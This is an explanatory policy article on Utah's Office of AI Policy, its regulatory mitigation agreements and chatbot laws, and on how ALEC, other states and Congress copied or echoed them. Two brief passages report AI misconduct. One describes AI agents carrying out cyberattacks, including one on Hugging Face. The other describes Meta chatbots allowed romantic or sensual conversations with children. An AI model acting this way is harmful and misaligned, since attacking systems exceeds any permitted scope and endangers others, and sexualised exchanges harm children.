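# Margaret Woolley Busse and the influence of Utah's AI policy on other states

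## How Utah's AI office and its mitigation agreements work

Margaret Woolley Busse heads the Utah Department of Commerce, the state agency that licenses professions and enforces consumer protection law. She has served in Governor Spencer Cox's cabinet since January 2021, for most of that time as the department's executive director and now as its commissioner. Her department houses the Office of AI Policy, which can make an agreement with a company to temporarily relax a state rule that hinders the company's AI product. Busse has presented this arrangement to officials across the country as a template.

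The office grew out of a task force that State Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss assembled in June 2023. Its members were legislators, AI entrepreneurs, academics and executive-branch officials, including Busse. When the office launched a year later, Cox said it could study AI and recommend laws between legislative sessions (TechBuzz News, 2024). Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, which leaves little time to write rules for a technology that changes monthly.

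### The 2024 act

Senate Bill 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), created the AI Policy Act and took effect on May 1, 2024. Cullimore and Moss sponsored it. Part of the bill covers generative AI, defined as a system that is trained on data, interacts with people through text, sound or images, and produces unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. A business that breaks a consumer protection law cannot use as a defense that the AI made the statement or carried out the act that broke it. The bill added a similar rule to the criminal code for people who commit an offense with the help of generative AI or prompt it to commit one.

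The bill also required businesses using generative AI in dealings covered by the state's consumer protection statutes to tell people, if asked, that they were not talking to a human. People in occupations that the Department of Commerce licenses or certifies had to disclose this without being asked, aloud at the start of a conversation or by electronic message before a written exchange. The state's Division of Consumer Protection could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

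The legislature narrowed these duties a year later (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the chapter of the state code that now holds the rules, a customer has to ask a "clear and unambiguous" question before a business must disclose that it is using AI. Licensed professionals have to disclose it unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health or financial data or offer medical, legal or financial advice. A business is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction.

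The rest of the 2024 bill created the Office of AI Policy, which Busse promotes. It placed the office in her department and let her appoint its director, and Zach Boyd got the post. The office runs a research programme called the learning laboratory and chooses a short "learning agenda" of topics where existing law has not kept up with AI. Every year before November 30, it reports its findings and any recommended laws to a legislative committee. It also negotiates regulatory mitigation agreements.

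### From application to signature

A regulatory mitigation agreement is a temporary contract between a company, the office and the agency whose rules are at issue. This type of programme, in which companies test products under relaxed rules and official supervision, is commonly called a regulatory sandbox. The office also uses the word "sandbox".

Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, can apply. Under the 2024 rules an applicant had to demonstrate five things to the office:

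- the technical expertise to develop and test the product responsibly
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- potential for substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement
- an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks
- a test whose scale, scope and duration are suitably limited in light of a risk assessment

The requirement on benefits is met if they *may* outweigh the risks. The office's plain-language guide, *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, gives a stricter requirement, that the likely benefits must outweigh the risks.

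The statute leaves the procedure to the office, which describes eight steps in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, a guide written mainly for healthcare products. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of two to ten pages. If the office is interested, it asks for an extended version, typically 20 to 50 pages, and sends that to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The company then provides its privacy policy, customer agreement and insurance terms, along with a working demonstration that the office's staff try to break. The two sides settle the text of the agreement only after this review. The office publishes the signed agreement with the proposal attached, leaving out trade secrets.

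Both the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign a mitigation agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The office and the agency can change how a rule applies to one company and one product, but only the legislature or the agency's ordinary rulemaking can change the rule for everyone.

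In 2024, the Utah Legislature allowed mitigation agreements to specify when a company would owe restitution to users, give the company time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty (a "cure period"), and reduce civil fines. It also allowed any other terms suited to the particular product. The office has read that last provision broadly. Its process guide offers safe harbors, which protect a company from state enforcement as long as it keeps to the negotiated standards, and outright exemptions from rules.

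Any legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify stays in force. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the relief applies only to enforcement by state agencies, so an injured user can still sue and federal regulators keep their authority. The state does not endorse a product by signing an agreement, and it accepts no responsibility for losses that a participant causes.

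The 2024 rules limited an agreement to 12 months. A company could request one 12-month extension, at least 30 days before the agreement ended. The office could remove a company at any time and for any reason. A company that broke the law or the agreement risked immediate removal and the usual civil and criminal penalties. When an agreement ends, the rule it relaxed applies again as before.

### What House Bill 320 changed

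Two years of practice led the Utah Legislature to revise the definition of a mitigation agreement in House Bill 320, the *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on May 6, 2026. The definition now explicitly permits a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. The 2024 definition had listed only milder relief and the catch-all, although another clause already mentioned requirements that an agreement might waive. The new definition no longer lists restitution.

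The bill also introduced the joint interpretation agreement, in which the company, the office and the responsible agency put in writing how an existing provision applies to the company's technology. The provision stays in force. This suits a company that fears it may be breaking a rule written before its product existed, and that would willingly comply if an authority explained how. The eligibility tests and time limits are the same as for a mitigation agreement.

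In 2024, state agencies were the only public bodies that could sign mitigation agreements. Since May 2026, the courts, state-funded schools and universities, and local governments have also been able to sign them. The maximum length of an agreement also rose from two years to three, because the office may now grant two extensions.

The bill added some oversight requirements and removed others. The office must now audit every participant regularly while an agreement is in force, and each agreement must state what the company will report for those audits and what it must disclose to consumers. But legislators repealed the section that required participants to immediately report any incident involving consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. Any such duty now depends on the terms of the agreement. For the newer medical pilots, such as Nolla Health's for acne, the office requires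 a report of any severe event within 24 hours. The bill also made limits on the number of users and the area of a test optional. The 2024 text required them, while the current text lists them as examples of limits an agreement "may include". The office's public guide still says every agreement must specify them.

The office, the learning laboratory and the power to sign agreements all rest on a temporary act. It would originally have lapsed on May 1, 2025, a year after it began. The Utah Legislature (2025) extended it, and the code section in the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) now gives July 1, 2027. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), a staff list from April 2026, includes the act among provisions that lapse without formal review unless legislators act in the 2027 session. The disclosure and liability rules would stay because they are in a separate chapter.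 A 12-month agreement signed after July 1, 2026 would outlast the law that authorizes it, and that law has no clause on what happens then.

### The ElizaChat agreement

The first company to go through this process was ElizaChat, a startup in Lehi, Utah, with an app that schools can offer to teenagers for help with relationships, emotions and personal goals. The company faced a licensing problem because only a licensed professional may practice mental health therapy in Utah, and a chatbot's conversations with an unhappy teenager can come to closely resemble therapy. Busse had raised this problem at the office's launch in July 2024, asking, "What kinds of activities conducted by chatbots must be licensed?"

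The agreement, announced on December 2, 2024, did not answer that question or license the app to give therapy. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the agreement gave ElizaChat a 30-day cure period to correct the problem if the app inadvertently strayed into conversations that only a licensed therapist may lead. The company then also had to connect the user with a licensed therapist and provide support to limit any harm. It had to maintain a safety protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. Consumer protection law continued to apply in full.

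ElizaChat was to roll out gradually, starting with trusted testers, including the office's own staff. Boyd had told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*, that he expected a small group of public school students to come first. The office's page on *ElizaChat* also describes parental consent, limits on the topics the app may discuss, regular company reports on safety and performance, and oversight shared with the Division of Professional Licensing.

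The regulatory relief was modest. ElizaChat got time to fix mistakes it was supposed to avoid anyway, and in exchange the state got data and a close view of a product it did not yet know how to regulate. The later agreements with Doctronic, on prescription refills, and with Nolla Health went much further. ElizaChat's chief executive, Dave Barney, said at the launch that the more the company showed the state, the better its chance to shape policy. That is a fair description of how the learning laboratory is meant to work, and it is also the reason to ask who else the state heard from.

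### From study to statute

Mental health was the laboratory's first topic, and its study led to a law. In the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report*, Busse and Boyd told legislators that they had surveyed licensed professionals across Utah, held a listening tour and convened panels and focus groups. About 5% of the state's therapists had reported harm to a client from AI. Clinicians and the companies selling the technology were unsure what they were allowed to do with it.

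Busse and Boyd proposed protections for consumers, a clarification that clinicians may use AI within certain bounds, and a safe harbor for developers. The clarification became a guidance letter to therapists, which Utah Policy covered in *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announces best practices from groundbreaking study*. The other two proposals went into the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025). Moss sponsored the bill, and it passed unanimously, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*.

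The law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It does not cover tools that only play scripted meditations or only match people with human therapists. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a supplier may not sell or share with third parties a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user typed, with some exceptions for health information. The supplier may share that information only with a care provider if the user consents, with the user's health plan if the user requests it, or with a contractor that needs it to make the chatbot work and follows federal health privacy rules.

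The supplier may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements, though it may advertise the chatbot itself. The chatbot must identify itself as AI before first use, again after more than seven days without use, and whenever a user asks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

The safe harbor is an affirmative defense, meaning the company has to prove it. It covers claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law, the same law that worried ElizaChat. The Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots* section requires a supplier using the defense to document its underlying models, training data and data practices. The supplier must also have filed a written safety policy with the licensing division and been following it at the time of the alleged violation. Among other things, the policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development,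 how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. That last requirement is demanding, and the section does not specify how a company should measure the risk.

Busse and Boyd wanted the safe harbor to cover certain negligence claims as well, but legislators left those out of the enacted version and loosened the conditions in return. The office's proposal called for a third-party safety audit and for human oversight until a product had proved safe, whereas the law requires regular objective reviews that "may include" outside audits. The office had also listed a rule that chatbots must put users' well-being ahead of engagement as a consumer protection for everyone, but the law makes it only a condition for companies that want the defense.

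Even so, the statute clearly draws on the study. Its ban on selling transcripts, advertising limits, disclosures and safe harbor all appeared earlier in the office's slides. ElizaChat had negotiated some protection against a licensing charge in exchange for safeguards. The statute made such protection available, in a different form, to any developer that files a policy and follows it.

The office says its next study, on how people can tell authentic media from AI fakes, helped inform a 2026 law on deepfakes. Its *Policy Work* page lists three topics for 2026: AI in healthcare, liability when an AI system contributes to harm, and AI agents that book, buy and move money for a person. As part of the healthcare study, the office is looking for gaps that a written interpretation from the state could close faster than a new law.

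## What Busse tells officials outside Utah

Busse was promoting Utah's approach nationally by June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In a June 12 op-ed, *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, Cox and Busse (2025) asked other states and federal agencies to consider "the Utah model", a standing AI office that runs a learning laboratory and signs mitigation agreements. The Utah Department of Commerce's *News and Media* page lists two more appearances that month. Busse joined a panel on AI governance at the AI+ Expo for National Competitiveness and discussed the office's aims and its work on mental health chatbots in a 22-minute podcast interview, NatSec Tech's *Margaret Busse on Balancing Innovation and Protection* (2025).

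On June 24 she argued on Utah radio that Congress should adopt the state's approach instead of the moratorium. "We've already had many states copy the legislation," she said, without naming any, according to KSL NewsRadio's *As federal government seeks AI moratorium, Utah offers alternative model* (2025).

Busse gave her fullest account on October 30, 2025, in a webinar for state and local officials hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. More than 600 people from 52 states and territories took part, according to the council's transcript, *AI Policy* (2025). Busse shared the session with Adam Segal, who directs the council's digital policy program.

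### The case for early, narrow rules

Busse's argument starts with social media. Cox and Busse blame "delayed, fragmented policymaking" for invasive data collection and for opaque algorithms that have contributed to mental health problems among young people. In early 2026 Busse said she saw the same business models in AI, with companies collecting personal data and making money from it. KSL interviewed her for *The trust factor*, which described her as leading Utah's legal fight against TikTok, Meta and Snap.

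The op-ed also warns that premature or overly broad regulation can stifle innovation, so its lesson cannot simply be to regulate sooner. The learning laboratory is meant to resolve this tension by having the state study a technology early but write rules only where it finds a particular harm or an outdated law that stands in the way.

She also makes a commercial case for rules. Utah's AI companies told the state that they needed the public to trust them, which she said almost surprised her and her colleagues. She told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that common guardrails would help build that trust, and that distrust would hold back American companies as they compete with China. At the Utah AI Summit that December, she cited polls in which more than half of Americans were more nervous than excited about AI, as TechBuzz News (2025) reported. She made the same point about data centers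 in the webinar, saying that people whose power bills rise because of AI will not care whether the country beats China.

The polls support her claim that people are anxious. Her evidence that regulation would reassure them is weaker, since it is mainly what companies told her. In the webinar, she cited no measure of whether Utahns trusted AI more since the office opened.

Busse then told the officials that Utah's recommendations deal with "the application or the deployment" of AI where it could cause harm, and do not try to govern the full development of a large language model. She said this was partly because states should not try to do the federal government's job.

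Events in 2026 tested that limit. Representative Doug Fiefia introduced a bill, separate from the governor's own AI initiative, that would have required the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers. The bill failed under pressure from the White House. AI agents then carried out a series of cyberattacks, including one by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Boyd told a legislative committee that the recent hacking incidents involved cutting-edge models not available to the public. According to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*, Boyd said lawmakers could consider protecting whistleblowers and making companies report their models' capabilities. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Cox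 asked Congress the same week for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection.

A rule about consumer applications does not cover a model that consumers cannot use yet. Reporting requirements would fill some of that gap and are compatible with the op-ed, which objects only to mandates on how companies create and develop AI. But they apply to developers before any product reaches the public, so they go further than the narrow approach Busse described to officials in 2025.

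### A template for Congress

Busse wants states to try out rules that Congress can later adopt. In the webinar she said the states could provide "a template" for national regulation, and she hoped the federal government would "take a page out of our playbook". She also complained that Congress suffered from "a fair amount of sclerosis" and put some of the blame on technology companies. They object to the patchwork of state privacy laws, but she said the same companies had killed federal privacy bills by lobbying against them.

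If Congress never acts, her plan leaves the country with the fragmented policymaking that she and Cox blame for the harms of social media. By December 2025 she was asking for federal action more directly. Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human* summarized a *National Review* op-ed in which Cox, Busse and Moss called for a strong national framework to protect families, workers and human agency.

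Her most specific federal proposal is to link state and federal sandboxes. Utah's agreements cannot relax federal rules. Busse told the webinar that Utah had discussed with "our federal partners" creating federal sandboxes that would explicitly coordinate with state ones. A company could then get relief from both governments for the same test. A month earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create a federal sandbox.

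The proposal addresses a limit of the state program, particularly in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. Busse did not name the federal agencies involved, say who would set the conditions of a joint test, or explain what would happen if only one government withdrew its relief.

In the same passage, she said that "several states," which she again did not name, had contacted Utah because they wanted to create something similar. This was a more modest claim than her statement on the radio in June that many states had already copied the law, since a state that asks Utah for advice may never introduce a bill.

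### Her answer on China

An official from Texas asked how cities and states could cooperate on AI while preserving American influence and values. In her reply, Busse disputed the common argument that the United States will lose to China if it restrains its AI companies. "I just don't think that's true," she said. She argued that the country did not have to sacrifice children's safety on Meta's AI companion, her main example, to beat China. She added that China does not allow TikTok at home because of the damage to children.

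Busse said that Meta's rules explicitly allowed eight-year-olds to have sexual conversations with the app. Her claim is stronger than the published finding. According to TechBuzz News, Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta policy let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said later that month that it was revising its guidelines.

Segal agreed with her about China. He said the right kind of regulation would help American companies innovate faster and lead international partners to trust them more.

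Busse's example shows that some rules do little to hold the country back in a race with China, since few people would argue that American AI depends on chatbots being allowed to flirt with children. The example does not settle harder cases, such as safety tests that delay the release of a leading model. Some Utah legislators remain unconvinced. At the September 2026 hearing, State Senator Dan McCay worried that too much oversight could make American labs fall behind Chinese ones, KSL reported.

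### Questions from Minnesota, Maine and Alaska

Much of the webinar consisted of practical questions. Senator Melissa Wiklund of Minnesota asked whether Utah had managed to work with companies as large as Google and Meta, whether it had a formal process for doing so, and what happened to a company that did not follow that process. Busse answered that most large companies have lobbyists in Utah and that the state had often changed the wording of bills after hearing from them. But she thought some companies held back because they could always sue. She said that Utah was the first state to pass a law regulating social media for minors and that the law drew a lawsuit. She expected the Supreme Court to have to decide whether algorithms and similar product features count as free speech.

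Busse did not describe any penalty for companies that don't join the mitigation program. The program is voluntary and appeals to companies that need relief from a state rule, so a large company that doesn't need relief has little reason to join. A state that copied Utah's office would still need ordinary legislation, and probably lawyers, to deal with the biggest firms.

Representative Lori Gramlich, the assistant majority leader of the Maine House, was drafting a bill on minors who use AI companions for therapy when she asked how Utah enforced its rules on AI and therapy. Busse said her department could pursue a therapy chatbot for practicing without a license, "because we don't issue licenses to bots". House Bill 452 offers developers a safe harbor from such action if they follow what Busse described as about ten best practices. She also told Gramlich that companies could not share or sell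 the data they collected, "period, full stop", but the statute has exceptions for health information.

Busse said AI companions were harder to regulate because they were difficult even to define. Her office was considering monitoring and reporting duties, a more protective version for children and limits on data collection. She told a police director from Kansas that a duty to flag suicidal conversations might also cover users who talk about bringing guns somewhere. Busse offered to share ideas with Gramlich and gave out her email address.

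The companion bill that followed, House Bill 438, failed in Utah's 2026 session. It would have penalized chatbots that engage in harmful conversations with minors, and it met overwhelming opposition from industry representatives, according to KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*. For states considering the same arrangement, its failure shows that a learning laboratory can study a problem and propose a narrow rule, but the companies affected can still stop the bill.

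Mackenzie Pope, who works for the Alaska Senate, asked where legislators and their staff could find independent analysis, since much of the material available to her seemed to repeat AI companies' press releases. Busse agreed that the knowledge gap was serious and said it had grown since large language models arrived. To direct the office, she had chosen someone who understood how the systems worked over a policy specialist, hiring Boyd, a professor of applied mathematics at Brigham Young University who was doing research on AI. Busse acknowledged that other governments would struggle to make similar hires because companies pay far more.

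This is probably the easiest part of the Utah model for a part-time legislature with few staff to copy. One technically trained official, available all year, can question a company's claims in a way most legislators cannot. Having such an official does not fully answer Pope's concern about independence, because Utah's office learns about particular products largely from companies that want something from the state. The office therefore relies on its outside reviewers and its own testing to check what those companies say.

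When Representative Ben Waxman of Pennsylvania suggested a tax or surcharge on companies that eliminate large numbers of jobs, Busse was reluctant to punish them. She again favored incentives, which would encourage employers to do more of the training. In a 2024 profile in Utah Business, she said she had grown up in a household where "regulation was a four-letter word", but had since come to believe that good rules can make competition fairer.

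### How much evidence she had

Busse had few results to show when she made this case in 2025. In their op-ed, Cox and Busse mentioned only one participating company, ElizaChat. In the webinar, Busse said the office had helped "many companies" but described only one, a mental health chatbot company that had asked for regulatory relief. She did not say in either the op-ed or the webinar how many people had used a product under an agreement, whether it had helped them, or what had gone wrong.

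The legislature passed House Bill 452 in the session that began a month after Utah announced the ElizaChat agreement, so results from the trial cannot have influenced the law much. In the webinar, Busse said only that the company's request had helped inform the bill.

The op-ed concludes that Utah's first year suggests states "don't have to choose between innovation and safety". One cautious agreement and one new statute could not establish that. They did show that the office could study a subject and produce a bill that passed unanimously. According to the op-ed, developers, professional associations, libertarian groups and consumer advocates all supported it. This is good evidence that the process can build agreement, but little evidence about whether chatbot users are safer.

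Busse is also judging her own program, which she knows well but has an interest in seeing succeed. Her department co-hosts the annual summit that promotes the state's approach. By early 2026 she could cite a more ambitious example, Doctronic's pilot for prescription renewals, which she told KSL would probably be more thorough than a doctor.

### Who designed the Utah model

Irina Faskianos, the webinar's moderator, introduced Busse as the person who "created" the office, while the event description calls her its cofounder. Busse said "we created" it. The op-ed credits Cullimore and Moss with sponsoring the act.

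Other accounts divide the credit differently. KSL calls Cullimore "the lawmaker behind the office". He and Moss also assembled the 2023 task force on which Busse served. The Utah Business profile credits Busse with leading the state's efforts to draft the rules and create the office, a job she said "came into my lap" when she had no time to spare. KSL's *Utah aims to be at forefront of AI technology* says only that she "helped build the framework" around the 2024 bill.

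"Cofounder" is the description of Busse that best fits these accounts. The two legislators convened the group and sponsored the bill, while Busse helped design the office, hired its director and has since run the department that houses it. It is unclear from these accounts who first proposed combining a learning laboratory with mitigation agreements.

Other Utah officials also promoted the result. At the office's launch in July 2024, Moss said legislators and their staff around the country often asked how Utah managed to pass bills like this one, TechBuzz News reported. Moss has since left the legislature to run the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity. He and Busse now lead the state's Pro-Human AI Task Force, and Cullimore is a member, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026). A legislator in another state who copied Utah's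 law could have learned about it from Busse, Moss or Cullimore.

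## What other states, legislator networks and Congress took from Utah

Busse said in June 2025 that many states had copied Utah's law, and a few months later that several had approached Utah about creating something similar. The strongest evidence of such influence is copied text, because if a bill repeats wording peculiar to Utah's act, that wording must have come from Utah, directly or through someone else. A statement by someone involved in a bill or program that the idea came from Utah is weaker evidence. The weakest is similar design, where two programs work in much the same way but no document connects them.

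A sandbox that resembles Utah's is poor evidence of Utah's influence because sandboxes existed before Utah's AI office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Britain started a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and Wyoming and Arizona modeled the first American ones on it in 2019. Utah opened one for legal services in 2020 and one for all industries in 2021. A state that lets companies test AI under relaxed rules could have taken the idea from any of these.

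### ALEC's model act

The *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* is the clearest copy of Utah's law. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of mainly conservative state legislators, published it as a model act, which is a draft law for legislators to introduce in their own states.

Like Utah's 2024 act, it combines an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a learning laboratory and regulatory mitigation agreements. The five tests for applicants match Utah's almost word for word, including the lenient "may outweigh" test for benefits. The time limits, the duty to report incidents and the office's power to remove participants are also worded almost identically.

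ALEC even reproduced Utah's drafting errors. Utah's 2024 definition of regulatory mitigation began with "when restitution to users may be required", which doesn't define anything, and ALEC's definition begins with the same fragment. Both texts also mention an "initial demonstration period" without defining it. Two sets of drafters are very unlikely to have made both mistakes independently.

ALEC also made changes, mostly in developers' favor. The office it proposes must identify regulatory barriers to AI and recommend ways to remove them. The office can also recommend rules to fill gaps in the law, but only for harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable". A precautionary rule, proposed before anyone has been hurt, would probably fail that test. Utah's act has no such threshold. In the preamble, ALEC complains of "panicked and misguided responses from government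 regulators" to earlier technologies.

The model act puts the office under the attorney general, who appoints its director. In most states voters elect the attorney general, so the governor would not control the office the way Utah's governor does through Busse's department.

ALEC also added two inventories. In one, the office reviews the state's existing laws, regulations and executive orders on AI and assesses whether each achieves its purpose without impeding the technology. The other lists the AI tools that state agencies use or are considering, with details such as the vendor, the cost and any testing for bias. ALEC's summary presents both as tasks the office will carry out, but the clause on agencies' tools makes the list optional, since each agency "may" compile one.

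The model act also repeals itself after one year, just as Utah's original act would have lapsed a year after it took effect.

ALEC's model act differs from Utah's 2024 bill mainly by omitting the bill's disclosure duties and liability rule. It also lacks Utah's clause allowing extra cybersecurity audits of higher-risk participants. A legislature that passed the model act would get Utah's system for relaxing rules without the consumer protections Utah enacted with it.

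In a post congratulating Cullimore and Moss, ALEC (2024) said their Utah bill had "later inspired" the model act. The post does not mention Busse, so the best-documented case of copying seems to have come through the bill's sponsors.

### From the model act to North Carolina

At least one state legislator has introduced ALEC's text. Senator Salvador filed the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 747* (2025) on March 25, 2025, three months before Busse said that many states had copied Utah. The bill uses the same terms as ALEC's text for the office, the learning laboratory and the mitigation agreements.

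Several details suggest that ALEC's model act was the immediate source for S 747. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 747* (2025) counts eight defined terms, the same number as in the model act, whereas Utah's 2024 act had twelve. Like ALEC's text and unlike Utah's, the bill has "whereas" clauses and includes identifying regulatory barriers among the office's purposes. It also repeats a qualification that ALEC added to the clause on removing participants who break the law. On one point it follows Utah instead, placing the office in the state's Department of Commerce.

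North Carolina's drafters tried to repair the faulty definition by turning the fragment about restitution into a condition on everything after it. Read literally, their version might offer relief only where a company could owe users money, which neither Utah nor ALEC seems to have intended.

The bill has not become law. The UNC School of Government's *AI Learning Agenda* gives its status as referred to the Senate's rules committee.

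ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* says that "many states across the country have already enacted or proposed similar legislation". But that claim covers every model policy in the toolkit, including one on intimate deepfakes, a subject on which ALEC counts related laws in at least 46 states. It is not evidence that any state has enacted the AI office in the model act. The model act does have influential supporters. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* notes that a Federalist Society project called it "the best option" for states that want life-saving AI innovations.

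### Connecticut's draft and Connecticut's law

Connecticut came closer than North Carolina to enacting Utah's text, and its drafters appear to have worked from that text rather than ALEC's model. The February 2026 draft of Senate Bill 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), proposed an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office, a learning laboratory and regulatory mitigation agreements. Its definition of artificial intelligence technology is identical to Utah's, while ALEC's model does not define the term. The draft also kept the cybersecurity audits that ALEC dropped and used Utah's annual reporting date, November 30.

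The drafters made the program stricter. An applicant had to show that its product might provide a benefit that "substantially outweighs" any known risk. Both the attorney general and the state's economic development commissioner had to approve each agreement. Companies would pay $5,000 to apply to the laboratory and could appeal a rejection.

At a hearing on March 4, the economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, said the bill would strengthen AI governance and attract innovation, according to WSHU's *CT lawmakers consider AI regulation, online safety bills* (2026). The committee approved a substitute bill on March 16. By April 2, the bill no longer included the office, the laboratory or the agreements and instead contained an instruction to plan a sandbox, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026).

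That instruction came from Governor Ned Lamont's proposals. CT Mirror reported that legislators had added parts of two bills he had requested, including the sandbox provisions. Lamont had also sought a sandbox plan in a 2025 bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). MultiState's *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy* called that earlier proposal similar to Utah's program, but this was an outside analyst's comparison, not a statement by Lamont about his source.

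Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026. The Connecticut law requires the economic development commissioner to develop a plan for a sandbox and to recommend any necessary legislation by January 1, 2028. No company can apply for relief until legislators pass another law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* correctly refers to "planning for" a sandbox, while Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* says the law creates one. The purpose statement in the official bill history still lists the policy office and the learning laboratory, which could mislead readers who do not check the act.

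The commissioner must also contact sandbox programs in other states about forming a reciprocal multistate program. Utah is an obvious candidate, although the act does not name it. But the section takes effect on July 1, 2027, the day Utah's program expires unless its legislature renews it.

Connecticut's act also regulates chatbots. Its rules on AI companions require companies to detect signs of suicide risk, refer users to help and tell them that they are talking to an AI. Utah's House Bill 452 also has disclosure rules, but its distinctive feature is the safe harbor for mental health chatbots. The overlap shows similar design at most. Connecticut's rules do not credit Utah, but statutes rarely acknowledge their sources, so borrowing remains possible.

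Connecticut's draft shows that Utah's text appealed to legislators outside ALEC's conservative network. State Senator James Maroney, who co-sponsored the bill, has led a multistate working group of legislators on AI. His support for a bill that once contained Utah's provisions does not mean the group endorsed Utah's approach.

### Texas, Delaware and Oklahoma

Texas has an operating AI sandbox, but there is no documented evidence that it drew on Utah's policy. House Bill 149, enacted in 2025, put the program in the state's Department of Information Resources, which consults a new AI council. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without the license or other authorization that state law would normally require. The attorney general and state agencies may not punish the company for violating a rule that the program has waived. The program cannot waive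 the act's own bans, such as the one on developing AI to encourage self-harm.

Another Texas bill from the same session, Representative Harrison's *H.B. No. 3808*, is closer to Utah's in name, proposing an "artificial intelligence learning laboratory". The phrase probably came from Utah or ALEC, but the bill defines AI systems differently and pairs the laboratory with an advisory council. Texas enacted its sandbox through a different bill, House Bill 149.

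In 2025 Delaware's legislature took up a different problem, passing a resolution that asked the state's AI commission to draft a sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance. State Senator Stephanie Hansen said the framework would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan that is working on the framework.

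The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let AI agents run a new kind of legal entity, the artificial intelligence company. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that companies would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield for its owners. Officials also hope to earn fees from these companies, since company taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state's revenue.

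Some of the safeguards resemble Utah's. An applicant would have to list each rule it wants relief from, and the agency that enforces a rule could block the sandbox committee from waiving it. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply. But the draft exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law and doesn't use Utah's terms for its laboratory and agreements. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee, said the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027.

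Oklahoma's House Bill 1916, the *Responsible Deployment of AI Systems Act* (2025), has less in common with Utah's law. It would require organizations that deploy AI to classify and assess their systems, a general duty that Utah does not impose. The bill exists only in its introduced version.

| Program | Who runs it | Time limit | What it can relax | Status | Link to Utah's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
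| Utah | Office in the Department of Commerce | Three years per agreement | State rules, if the responsible regulator agrees | Operating; expires July 1, 2027 unless renewed | Original |
| ALEC model | Office under the attorney general | Two years per agreement | State rules, by agreement with the relevant agencies | Introduced in North Carolina | Copied text and stated credit |
| Texas | Department of Information Resources | 36 months per test, with extensions for good cause | Licensing and other state rules, except House Bill 149's bans | In force since January 2026 | Similar design |
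| Delaware | Committee chaired by the secretary of state | Whole program ends after 30 months | State rules, unless the responsible agency refuses | Draft bill | Similar design |
| Connecticut | Economic development commissioner prepares the plan | Not yet set | Not yet set | Recommendations due by January 1, 2028 | Copied text in the draft; similar design in the law |

### The SANDBOX Act and Kennedy's proposal

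Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025. Under the bill, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run a program that temporarily exempts AI companies from federal rules. IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* says the exemptions would last two years, while LegisLetter's *S. 2750* says they could last up to ten years in total. The bill's latest recorded action is its referral to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

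Chris Koopman, who runs the Utah-based Abundance Institute, told KSL that the bill was "definitely a Utah model". Cruz's own account, in the Senate Commerce Committee release, credits Utah with pioneering a sandbox, but that credit is for the 2021 program for all industries. The release mentions that program as background, alongside those of Britain, Wyoming and Arizona, and does not show that Cruz drew on the AI office Busse helped to create.

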